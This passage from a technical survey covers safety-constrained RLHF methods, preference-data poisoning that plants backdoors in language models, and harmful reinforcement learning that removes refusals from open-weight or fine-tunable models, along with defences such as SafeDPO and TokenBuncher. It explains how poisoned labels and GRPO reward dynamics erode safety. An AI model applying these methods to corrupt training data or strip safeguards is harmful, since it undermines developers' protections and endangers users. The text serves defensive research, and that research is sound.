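3. Answer the $m$ test prompts and compute an upper bound on the expected cost, $\bar c+t\,s/\sqrt m$, where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution.
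4. Release the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

If the developer chooses a 10% risk of error, HC-RLHF returns a model that breaks the limit in at most 10% of runs. In 30 trials with a small model and a limit of zero, it never returned a model that broke the limit. In another experiment, HC-RLHF met all five limits tested and Safe RLHF failed the two strictest, although there was only one trial per limit. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers as more harmless on 46 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29.

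The guarantee still applies only to an average. In the rare-prompt example with 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound would be about 0.006, so the policy would pass easily. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge.

Another weakness of HC-RLHF is that its cost model learns only from comparisons, without the safety labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. The test can show with high confidence that the average score is below zero, but a score below zero doesn't necessarily mean an answer is safe.

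Certifiable Safe RLHF, or CS-RLHF, removes the moving multiplier. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is above the limit:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-d\big)$$

The objective also includes the usual KL penalty. In the worked example, any $\lambda$ of about 2.75 or more gives the same 5% probability of an unsafe answer, because the safety penalty disappears once the policy meets the limit. By contrast, fixing $\lambda$ at 4 in the ordinary Lagrangian would lower that probability to 1.5% and give up more reward than necessary.

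The "certifiable" part is a theorem. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. Pandit and colleagues state it for rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, but that range needs a $\lambda$ twice as large. The theorem applies to the best policy, which training may not find. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate $\lambda$ by experiment instead of calculating it from $R_{\max}$.

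Pandit and colleagues also replace the cost model. When Safe RLHF collects $k$ answers to a prompt, it gets $k$ safety labels but $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. The comparisons can outweigh the labels and give a harmless answer a positive cost because it is slightly less safe than the others. On 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, Safe RLHF's cost model accepted only 94 as safe, but human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. CS-RLHF instead uses a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled answers. Its scores run from 0 to 1, so no answer can have a large negative cost that offsets the positive costs of other answers.

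By this classifier's own scores, CS-RLHF answered 106 of 120 jailbreak prompts safely, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. Human judges saw a smaller difference, giving CS-RLHF a 59% win rate against Safe RLHF for harmlessness across 1,172 prompts, with ties counted as half a win. The penalty is zero at an average cost of 0.0045. Pandit and colleagues say that their constraint applies to the average and not to each answer, so the rare-prompt problem remains.

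### A limit on every answer

SafeDPO returns to the stricter goal of allowing no unsafe answers at all. Earlier methods had brought the average limit into DPO, such as Constrained DPO, which Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a cheaper alternative to Safe RLHF. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, instead treat every unsafe answer as if its reward were minus infinity. The best policy then gives unsafe answers zero probability and divides the rest among safe answers in the usual way:

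$$\pi^*(y \mid x)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe}\\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe}\end{cases}$$

This needs no reward model, cost model or multiplier. Any safe answer must beat any unsafe one, so it is enough to edit the preference pairs before running DPO:

- If the preferred answer is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
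- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

SafeDPO can also add a margin $\Delta$ to the loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, to push the two further apart in training. *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety training, calls this margin a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the best policy unchanged, and their model was already much safer without it. A margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

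In the worked example, the best SafeDPO policy always gives the safe answer, however rare the prompt is. Real training only approaches this. In a human evaluation, SafeDPO scored 0.943 out of 1 for safety, close to Safe RLHF's 0.932 and far above the 0.43 of the model they both started from. The two methods differed more on XSTest, which tests both safety and over-refusal. All of SafeDPO's answers to the 200 unsafe prompts were harmless, compared with 84.5% of Safe RLHF's, but SafeDPO also refused more harmless requests. Because SafeDPO uses safety labels directly, a wrong label can train the model towards the harmful answer.

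### Translating explicit defences into RLHF

A developer could also adapt the explicit defences designed for SFT. The table shows what each becomes and what evidence supports it.

| Defence in SFT | Form in RLHF | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adding refusals to the data | An extra SFT loss on refusals | Safe RLHF used such a loss with ordinary instructions; its use with refusals is a derivation |
| Staying close to a safe model | A KL term on harmful prompts | Derivation |
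| Projecting updates | The same projection | Derivation |
| Filtering data | Filtering prompts, labels or rewards | Experiments on labels and rewards; filtering prompts is a derivation |

**Refusal examples.** RLHF has no list of target answers to which one could add refusals, but it can have a second loss:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{safe}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

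Dai and colleagues used a loss of this form to preserve the model's general abilities, with the Alpaca instructions in place of $D_{\text{safe}}$. Kaczér and colleagues also mixed harmless instructions into their small reinforcement learning test, described earlier, and found no loss of accuracy. These results suggest that an extra loss is compatible with reinforcement learning, but they don't show how well refusals would protect a model.

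Other prompts can't dilute this loss as they can a limit on the average, because the refusals are a separate dataset. But the loss has a fixed weight, while the reward for harm may vary. If $D_{\text{safe}}$ contained the prompt from the worked example with its safe answer, a weight of $\gamma=2.6$ would hold the probability of the unsafe answer to 5%. If the reward for the unsafe answer were 5 instead of 2, the same weight would let that probability rise to 29%, whereas a multiplier would adjust to the higher reward.

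**Closeness to a safe model.** The ordinary KL penalty already applies to harmful prompts, but with the same weight as everywhere else. A developer could add a stronger penalty for them:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)-\beta_h\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{harm}}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x)\big]\Big]$$

where $D_{\text{harm}}$ is a set of harmful prompts and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is a fixed model that refuses them. Suppose that $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ gives the unsafe answer only 0.1% of the time and is also the reference model. With a total KL weight of 1 on this prompt, training for a reward of 2 raises that to 0.7%. With a weight of 0.1, the value that Dai and colleagues used, it rises to almost 100%. The extra term would let a developer keep the low weight for ordinary prompts, where the model needs room to learn. It would still not be a true limit,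 since a reward of 10 would raise the unsafe answer to 96% even with a weight of 1.

The safe model also has to stay fixed across rounds. In Safe RLHF, each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model. In the original worked example, three such rounds without a cost limit would raise the probability of the unsafe answer from 10% to 45%, then 86%, then 98%.

Safe LoRA's update projection can be applied to RLHF unchanged, because the formula $P\,\Delta W$ acts on the weight change itself, whatever loss produced it. It may not be as effective there, since DPO and SFT seemed to change the model along different directions in the Patcher experiments. A developer would need to check that the projection covers the directions along which reinforcement learning makes harmful changes.

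**Data filtering.** In SFT, developers can filter the answers before the model trains on them, but in RLHF the answers don't exist until the policy generates them, which leaves three things to filter.

The developer can remove harmful prompts so that training never rewards an answer to them. But the policy then gets no practice in refusing, and a cost limit has no harmful answers to penalise. Training on harmless prompts could also weaken refusals, as it does in SFT. Dai and colleagues instead added more harmful prompts.

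The developer can filter the preference labels. Kim and colleagues tested this by removing every pair in which the preferred answer was unsafe, then running ordinary DPO. The share of harmless answers on the unsafe prompts in XSTest rose only from 14.5% to 26.5%. Filtering stops training from rewarding unsafe answers without teaching the model to avoid them. SafeDPO, which swaps the labels in many of those pairs instead of discarding them, reached 100%.

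Finally, the developer can change the *rewards* by subtracting a penalty for harmful answers. Dai and colleagues tested this with fixed multipliers on the penalty, and none worked as well as a multiplier that adapts.

### Why implicit defences enter only through the starting weights

As in SFT, an implicit defence can affect RLHF only through the starting weights, because nothing in the RLHF objective refers to the model's earlier training. Those weights determine the policy's first answers and how it responds to the first updates. They usually also serve as the reference model, so a developer's KL penalty keeps the policy near the defended model, but an attacker who controls the training can drop that penalty.

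It is possible to work out which effects of an implicit defence should carry over from SFT. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Each term on the right is an SFT update on an answer the policy generated, multiplied by the reward. If the starting weights make SFT on harmful answers slow or destructive, reinforcement learning that rewards the same answers should be slow or destructive too.

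Unlike SFT on harmful answers, reinforcement learning directly makes low-scoring answers less likely. When the reward favours harm, those answers include refusals. A defence that simulates only SFT therefore does not prepare the model for training that directly suppresses refusals. This may help explain why DPO, which also makes rejected answers less likely, broke Patcher's defence.

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy produces. If a defended model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts, a run that generates 100,000 answers will probably never produce one, so there will be no harmful answer to reinforce. Yet with a reward of 2 for the harmful answer, 0 for the alternatives and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy in theory would give the harmful answer more than 99% of the time. An implicit defence of this kind would make the harmful optimum hard for training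 to find, but would not change it.

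## What protects RLHF when the preference labels are corrupted?

A developer who controls the whole training process can still train on incorrect labels. Preference labels are expensive to collect, so many developers use public datasets or labels from contractors, and few can check every label. Some labels will be wrong by accident, and others may have been corrupted deliberately, which researchers call *preference poisoning*.

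### How a false label reaches the model

In RLHF, the reward model trains on any false labels, and the policy then trains on the reward model's scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so a false label enters the policy's loss directly.

A single preference pair shows what happens there. Write $u=\log\big(\rho(y_w)/\rho(y_l)\big)$ for how far the policy has moved towards the better answer, compared with the reference model. The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta u)$. Swapping the label turns $u$ into $-u$, and the gradients are

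$$\text{correct label: } -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta u)\big)\,\nabla u \qquad\qquad \text{flipped label: } +\beta\,\sigma(\beta u)\,\nabla u$$

Gradient descent raises $u$ on a correct label and lowers it on a flipped one. At the start $u=0$, so the two updates are equal in size. Once the policy has learned the comparison well enough that $\sigma(\beta u)=0.9$, the gradient has size $0.1\beta$ for a correct label and $0.9\beta$ for a flipped one, so one flipped label cancels nine correct ones for the same comparison. The same is true of the reward model's loss, with the gap between two rewards in place of $\beta u$.

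If labelling errors are random, correct labels usually outnumber them. With 10% of labels wrong, training on this comparison would settle at $\sigma(\beta u)=0.9$, and the policy would still favour the better answer. If false labels are concentrated on one kind of prompt, there may be few correct labels to counter them, even if the false ones are a tiny share of the dataset.

### How much corruption changes behaviour

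In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added corrupted pairs amounting to 1–5% of two public datasets, to make a model mention a particular company or group favourably or unfavourably. The resulting reward models preferred such answers to the ones people had originally chosen in 80% to 95% of comparisons. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the corruption. The final language model picked up the intended behaviour in 18 of 24 cases.

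*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models with DPO, corrupting 3% or 5% of the preference data. Most of the models behaved almost normally unless a prompt contained a particular cue. Behaviour that depends on such a cue is called a *backdoor*. In tests that tried to insert a name into answers, the cue raised the name's frequency by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by more than 80 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not reliably safer.

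DPO seems easier to corrupt than RLHF. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that poisoning 0.5% of the data could be enough to plant a backdoor with DPO. Backdoor attacks on methods based on PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF, needed at least 4%. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, unlike DPO, can reward a harmful answer only if the policy produces it.

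However, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) looked for emergent misalignment in reward models and in language models trained on the same 1,000 preference pairs, and found that it affected the reward models most. False labels on one subject might therefore distort the reward model's scores on others.

### Cleaning the data

The most direct defence is to find and remove the false labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. The most consistent method discarded a pair when most of six publicly available reward models disagreed with its label. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, this raised the trained model's average score from a separate reward model from 6.3 to 8.5. Flipping the same labels instead lowered the score to 3.2.

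SafeDPO, by contrast, did much better by swapping labels than by discarding pairs. This may be because its safety labels show which answer is unsafe, while a vote among reward models is a guess about which answer is better.

Yeh and Li used the datasets as published, without known false labels, so their results don't show how many errors each method catches. They also didn't test the methods against an attacker. Baumgärtner and colleagues consider detection ineffective against their corrupted pairs, which closely resembled the genuine ones.

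### Methods that assume random errors

Other methods keep all the data and change the loss. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides them into those that assume a particular kind of error and those that optimize for the worst case among datasets similar to the training set.

A well-known method of the first type, rDPO, assumes that each label is wrong with the same probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. If $\ell(z)$ is the loss for the label as given, with $z=\beta u$, and $\ell(-z)$ the loss for the opposite label, rDPO minimises

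$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average over random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. With $\varepsilon=0.3$ it becomes $1.75\,\ell(z)-0.75\,\ell(-z)$, so each label's gradient at the start of training is 2.5 times as large as in ordinary DPO. The larger gradient makes up for the labels that random errors cancel out. If an attacker has chosen the false labels so that they don't cancel, the correction amplifies them too.

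Real error rates also vary between answers, because people disagree more about some than others. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate a separate error rate for each answer. They point out that noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to determine these rates. For example, if 60% of annotators call an answer safe, the answer could be safe and misjudged by 40%, or unsafe and misjudged by 60%.

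CleanRM resolves the ambiguity with a small set of trusted labels, 5% of the training data in the main experiments. It adjusts its estimated error rates until the corrected labels match the trusted ones on similar answers, then uses those rates in a loss much like rDPO's. After reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model, Qwen3-8B scored 0.79 for safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 0.67 when the reward model was trained directly on the noisy labels. This test simulated labelling mistakes, not an attack.

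Papers on deliberate corruption may still test only random errors. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) gives theoretical results for DPO and rDPO under corruption, but its experiments flip labels at random.

### Robust DPO under a budget of flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) makes no assumption about which labels are false. The attacker can flip any $K$ of the $N$ labels but can't change the prompts or answers. The defender knows an upper limit on $K$ and has no trusted labels.

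Their analysis covers *log-linear* policies, in which $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}$ and $\psi$ is a fixed numerical description of the prompt and answer. Here $\nabla u$ is the constant vector $v=\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)$. Subtracting the two gradients given earlier shows that a flip always changes the gradient by $\beta v$, whatever the current weights. The defender can therefore compute the most each label could shift the gradient, $s_i=\beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, before training and without knowing whether the label is false.

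The main method, Trim-K, discards the $K$ pairs with the highest $s_i$ and runs DPO on the remaining set $G$:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{i\in G}-\log\sigma\big(\beta u_i(\theta)\big)$$

A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Neither version tries to identify the false labels. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any choice of $K$ flips, the gradient in Trim-K differs from that of DPO on the full, clean dataset by at most

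$$\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score and $\delta$ is the highest score among the pairs kept. The first term limits the error from discarding data, and the second limits the effect of false labels that remain.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, 100 of them flipped, and the top 100 pairs score 1 while the rest score 0.1. In ordinary DPO, the flips could shift the gradient by up to 0.1. With Trim-K, the surviving flips can shift it by only 0.011, but discarding data could add up to 0.11. This worst-case total is higher than ordinary DPO's, and always will be with this formula. The guarantee therefore limits the damage but doesn't prove that trimming helps. Whether it does depends on how much the model would have learned from the discarded pairs.

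If training stays within a bounded region where the loss is sufficiently curved, the gradient bound also limits how far the final policy is from the clean one, however long training lasts. Yang and colleagues increase the curvature by adding a penalty on the weights' distance from the reference model, similar to Lisa's proximal term.

They tested the methods on 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. The table gives the KL divergence between the clean DPO policy and each method's policy, so lower is better. In the "highest-impact" column, the flipped labels were those with the highest $s_i$. In the "targeted" column, the attacker chose which labels to flip to steer the policy towards a particular goal. WDPO is a worst-case method designed for shifts in the data.

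| Method | No flips | Random | Highest-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with distance penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with distance penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

rDPO was the best method against random errors and by far the worst against the targeted attack. Trim-K was excellent when the attacker flipped exactly the labels it discards. Against the targeted attack it removed only 42% of the false labels, along with many correct ones, and did worse than no defence. Most of the protection in that column came from the distance penalty, and trimming added a little.

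In smaller tests on three datasets, every method with the penalty ended up further from the clean policy than ordinary DPO when only 5% of labels were false. Corruption at about that level changed models' behaviour in the studies above. The penalty tests trained simple policies on fixed text features, not whole language models, and measured distance from a clean policy instead of harmful answers. In a neural network, the effect of a flipped label changes as the weights change, so the guarantee does not directly apply.

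### Corruption spread over several stages

A model usually goes through SFT before preference training, often with data from different sources. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrupted the data for both stages to install a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Clean DPO or PPO after SFT reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero when only the SFT data was corrupted, but the backdoor returned when the preference data was corrupted too.

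With DPO, the effects of corrupting the two stages added up. On the smallest model, corrupting 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave a success rate of 92.8%, and splitting the same total percentage between the stages gave 100%. The corruption percentages are not strictly comparable, because the SFT figure is a share of the refusal examples. With PPO, neither kind of corruption had much effect alone, but the combination largely succeeded on the larger models. This fits the earlier explanation for PPO's resistance, since corrupted SFT data can teach the policy the harmful answers that a corrupted reward model then reinforces.

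Sanderson and colleagues call the false reassurance from testing stages separately the "single-attacker illusion". A developer who tests the SFT data by following it with clean preference training, or tests the reward model's data on a clean SFT model, will see almost no harm, even though a model trained on both datasets can still fail.

Robust DPO's guarantee also doesn't cover a backdoor that SFT has already put into the starting weights. The guarantee compares the result with what clean DPO would produce from the same starting weights and reference model, so a policy can be close to the clean DPO result and still keep any part of the backdoor that clean DPO wouldn't have removed.

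In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a clean DPO stage largely suppressed a backdoor introduced during SFT, and corrupting the later PPO stage did not bring it back. A backdoor introduced during DPO was more likely to persist.

### Why a safety constraint needs a trusted source

A cost limit can counteract a corrupted reward only if the costs are reliable. In the previous section's example, the safe answer had a reward of 0, the unsafe answer had a reward of 2, and the limit on expected cost was 0.05. If false preference labels raised the unsafe answer's reward to 5, its probability without a constraint would be 94%.

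**With a clean cost model**, the unsafe answer still has a cost of 1 and the safe one a cost of 0. The constraint still holds the unsafe answer's probability at 5%, but the corruption raises the multiplier needed to do this from 2.75 to 5.75.

A cost model trained on the same corrupted labels might also assign the unsafe answer a cost of 0. The limit is then always met, so the multiplier stays at zero and the unsafe answer's probability is 94% again. If the false labels reverse the costs, the limit applies to the safe answer instead, and the constraint would raise the unsafe answer's probability from 45% to 95% even with the original reward of 2.

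A stricter constraint doesn't help if the cost model was trained on corrupted labels. RePO and the statistical test in HC-RLHF both use the cost model's scores, so they would enforce or certify the wrong behaviour just as strictly. Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness don't guarantee separate sources. Chittepu and colleagues took both kinds from one dataset, as Safe RLHF had done, so anyone able to tamper with that dataset could corrupt both the reward model and the cost model. The classifier that Pandit and colleagues use as a cost model is easier to protect, because a developer could check all 2,500 of its labelled answers by hand.

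SafeDPO has no cost model, but with clean safety labels it could correct any preference label that falsely ranks an unsafe answer above a safe one. Refusal data must be clean too. Sanderson and colleagues introduced their SFT backdoor through the refusal examples, so a developer who reused those examples as a safeguard during RLHF would train the backdoor in again.

Some direct evidence suggests that a clean source of reward model data helps. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among a corrupted language model's answers. The reward model seldom chose the answers the attacker wanted unless they made up most of the options. The researchers did not then train the language model on those choices. They recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the SFT data.

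A clean cost model can still miss a backdoor because it scores only the answers the policy gives during training. If the cue never appears in the training prompts, the policy may give no harmful answer to penalise. If the cue appears in only a few prompts, the average cost can stay within the limit while the backdoor remains, as in the earlier rare-prompt example.

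## Which defences survive harmful reinforcement learning?

Harmful reinforcement learning (harmful RL) trains a model the way RLHF does, but with a reward that favours harmful answers. Anyone can do this to a model whose weights are public. Customers of services that run reinforcement learning can do it too, because they supply the reward. A cost limit or clean preference labels can't protect a model with public weights, because the person training it wants it to be harmful.

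### Training without harmful answers to copy

SFT needs a target answer for every prompt, so an attacker must first find or write harmful answers. Reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a way to score the model's answers, but it can make progress only if some of those answers score higher than others.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training language models, shows this clearly. For each prompt the policy writes $K$ answers, which receive rewards $R_1,\dots,R_K$. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

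$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a harmful request, and the reward is a harmfulness rating from 0 to 10. If the model refuses every time, all four rewards are 0. Each reward equals the average, so all four advantages are zero and the reward has no effect on the weights. Implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma_R$ to avoid dividing by zero in this case. If one answer complies and the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 8, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 3.46. The three refusals get advantages of −0.58 and the compliant answer gets 1.73, so the update pushes the model towards compliance.

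GRPO divides by $\sigma_R$, which makes the defender's task harder because it magnifies small differences in reward between refusals. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.01 give almost exactly the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 8, so a defence that only keeps rewards low can fail.

RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt but does not divide by the spread, so small differences in reward stay small. REINFORCE++ compares rewards across prompts, and PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. With either of these, identical refusals can still have non-zero advantages. But the updates are small, because training on an answer the model was already almost certain to give barely changes that answer's probability.

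### Harmful RL compared with harmful SFT

*TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of harmful training on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using similar amounts of computing time. It measured the harmful score on the 400 requests in HarmBench and used a larger model to rate how much each answer would help someone carry out the request. It also tested the models on school mathematics (GSM8K) and introduced WMDP-evil, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, reworded so that the person asking states a malicious purpose. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

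| Harmful training | Harmful score | Helpfulness to attacker (0–10) | GSM8K | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 4.2 | 89.4% | 15.0% |
| SFT, lowest learning rate | 22.8% | 5.4 | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| SFT, 10 times the lowest | 38.3% | 7.5 | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| SFT, 50 times the lowest | 44.0% | 7.0 | 49.4% | 11.8% |
| RL (GRPO) | 45.0% | 9.0 | 89.2% | 65.3% |

Gentle SFT left many refusals in place, and stronger SFT badly damaged the model's mathematical ability. RL removed as many refusals as the strongest SFT did, but with almost no loss of mathematical ability. The results were similar for the other two models.

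The rise in the WMDP-evil score from 15% to 65% mostly shows that the attacked model refused less often and answered from existing knowledge, rather than from hazardous facts learned through RL. Guessing would score 25%, so the original model's 15% reflects refusals.

SFT trains a model to imitate answers from another source, including their style and mistakes, whereas RL strengthens answers the model can already write. This probably explains much of the difference in ability, so the size of the gap may depend on the SFT answers, which came from one public dataset.

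Each RL run took less than two GPU hours. According to Feng and colleagues, turning a raw pre-trained model into an assistant with no safety training takes 500 to 2,560 GPU hours. Even if a defence multiplied the compute needed for harmful RL by 250, an attacker would still need less compute than if they started from a raw pre-trained model.

Harmful RL also works through a commercial service. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) spent about $20 on one and removed most of the safety behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. A judge model's average harmfulness rating, expressed as a percentage, rose from 5% to 53% on requests like those used in training, and from below 1% to 68% and 79% on two other sets of requests.

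### What happened to the older defences

Feng and colleagues ran harmful RL against models protected by RepNoise, CTRAP, Booster and SEAM, four defences designed to resist SFT. The attacks used GRPO, PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++. The table gives the harmful score on HarmBench before and after the attack; the score after the attack is an average over the four algorithms. The last row is the team's own defence.

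| Defence | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% → 46.7% | 7.8% → 44.4% | 21.5% → 52.6% |
| RepNoise | 3.0% → 51.1% | 6.0% → 47.0% | 7.8% → 48.1% |
| CTRAP | 0.3% → 36.1% | 1.0% → 35.4% | 2.8% → 42.1% |
| Booster | 0.3% → 38.0% | 0.5% → 38.9% | 0.0% → 41.9% |
| SEAM | 2.3% → 43.5% | 9.8% → 39.4% | 4.5% → 43.3% |
| TokenBuncher | 0.0% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 0.0% → 0.4% |

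Most of the older defences made the models look very safe before the attack. After the attack, none of the older defences lowered the harmful score by more than about a quarter compared with no defence, and both Qwen models scored slightly worse with RepNoise than without it. Feng and colleagues tracked harmfulness during training and found that the older defences stopped protecting the models within 50 steps.

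CTRAP and SEAM are designed to ruin a model that undergoes harmful training, and a count of unsafe answers could miss that damage. SEAM's trap seems to have mostly failed. After GRPO, the judge rated the answers of the SEAM-protected Qwen2.5-7B 8.5 out of 10 for helpfulness to an attacker, compared with 9.0 for the unprotected model. CTRAP did somewhat better, at 6.0.

The older defences probably failed because they were built to resist training that imitates a fixed dataset, while RL strengthens outputs the model itself generates. Feng and colleagues also used each method's default settings, so careful tuning for these models might have improved the results. Booster, for example, is known to be sensitive to its settings.

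### Short, uniform refusals

A defence designed for RL can instead try to leave the reward with nothing to work on. Cao (2025), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, calls this approach Reward Neutralization. Its goal is a policy for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(y \mid x)}\big[r_{\text{attack}}(x,y)\big]\approx c\quad\text{for every harmful prompt } x$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the attacker's reward and $c$ is a low constant.

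Ordinary refusals don't meet this goal because they vary. Some explain the danger or offer related advice, and a harmful reward can favour those that reveal more. Cao shows this happening when an unprotected model is asked how to break into a Wi-Fi network. At the start, the model refused outright. After 10 steps it still refused but added some tips, and its response was rated 2 out of 10. After 20 steps it complied and was rated 9.

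Reward Neutralization removes the intermediate answers by training the model with GRPO to refuse as briefly as possible. The defensive reward is highest for a bare refusal and lower for any explanation, even if the model still declines. Cao trained separately for biochemical hazards and cybercrime, using 60 to 80 prompts for each. The next table shows harmfulness on a scale of 0 to 10 during an attack on new prompts, without and with the defence.

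| Model | Before the attack | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.9 / 1.1 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 9.0 / 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 / 0.1 | 2.5 / 0.1 | 4.8 / 1.5 | 7.9 / 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.3 / 0.0 | 8.4 / 0.0 | 8.9 / 0.0 | 7.3 / 0.0 |

The defended models' scores stayed at or below 2 throughout, and Ministral's did not change. Qwen's result is less reassuring because its score was still rising when the test ended. Undefended Qwen also resisted longer than the other undefended models, so 200 steps may have been too few to show whether the protection lasts.

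Cao's formula also sets too weak a condition to stop GRPO from learning. GRPO learns nothing only when all the answers sampled for a prompt score the same, and a policy's answers can score differently even when their average reward is low. Short refusals help because they give a scorer few differences to detect, but they don't guarantee equal scores.

The evaluation was small, with 20 test prompts for each kind of harm, and it didn't test general ability. Its harmfulness ratings used the same criteria as the attacker's reward. After 185 steps of attack, one defended model answered a request about making a toxic gas with "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved." This answer is harmless but isn't a refusal, which shows that training had changed the model. Some of the low scores may therefore come from damage to the model rather than the absence of a reward signal.

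Cao argues that short refusals also defeat preference-based methods such as DPO, but they would do so only if the preference pairs came from the defended model itself. An attacker can instead use harmful answers written elsewhere.

### Making the model certain

TokenBuncher starts from a similar idea but measures uniformity directly, through *entropy*. If a model gives each possible next token $v$ the probability $\pi(v)$, the entropy is

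$$H=-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$$

A model that gives two tokens equal probability has an entropy of 0.69. If it gives one of them a probability of 99.9%, the entropy is 0.008. As entropy approaches zero, the model writes the same answer every time.

Feng and colleagues support the idea with a bound on the policy gradient:

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert\le C\sqrt{\bar H}$$

Here $J$ is the attacker's objective, including any KL penalty, and $\bar H$ is the policy's average entropy over answers to the training prompts. The constant $C$ depends on the largest possible reward, the strength of the KL penalty and how strongly the weights affect the model's output scores.

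In the proof, the policy samples an answer $y$, and the update changes the model's scores in the direction $e_y-\pi$, where $e_y$ is a list with 1 for the sampled answer and 0 for all others, and $\pi$ lists the probabilities. If $y$ had a probability of 99.9%, this difference is close to zero. Its squared length, averaged over samples, is $1-\sum_y\pi(y)^2$, which never exceeds the entropy. In the example with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, the average is 0.002 and the entropy is 0.008. Multiplying by the largest possible reward signal and the effect of the weights gives the bound.

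Low entropy doesn't by itself make a model safe, since harmful answers could also have low entropy. TokenBuncher therefore relies on starting from a model that usually refuses. In a test on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the original model gave unsafe answers to 24.8% of HarmBench requests. TokenBuncher reduced this to 12.5%. The defence held under harmful RL, but the model still gave unsafe answers to 11.5% of requests afterwards.

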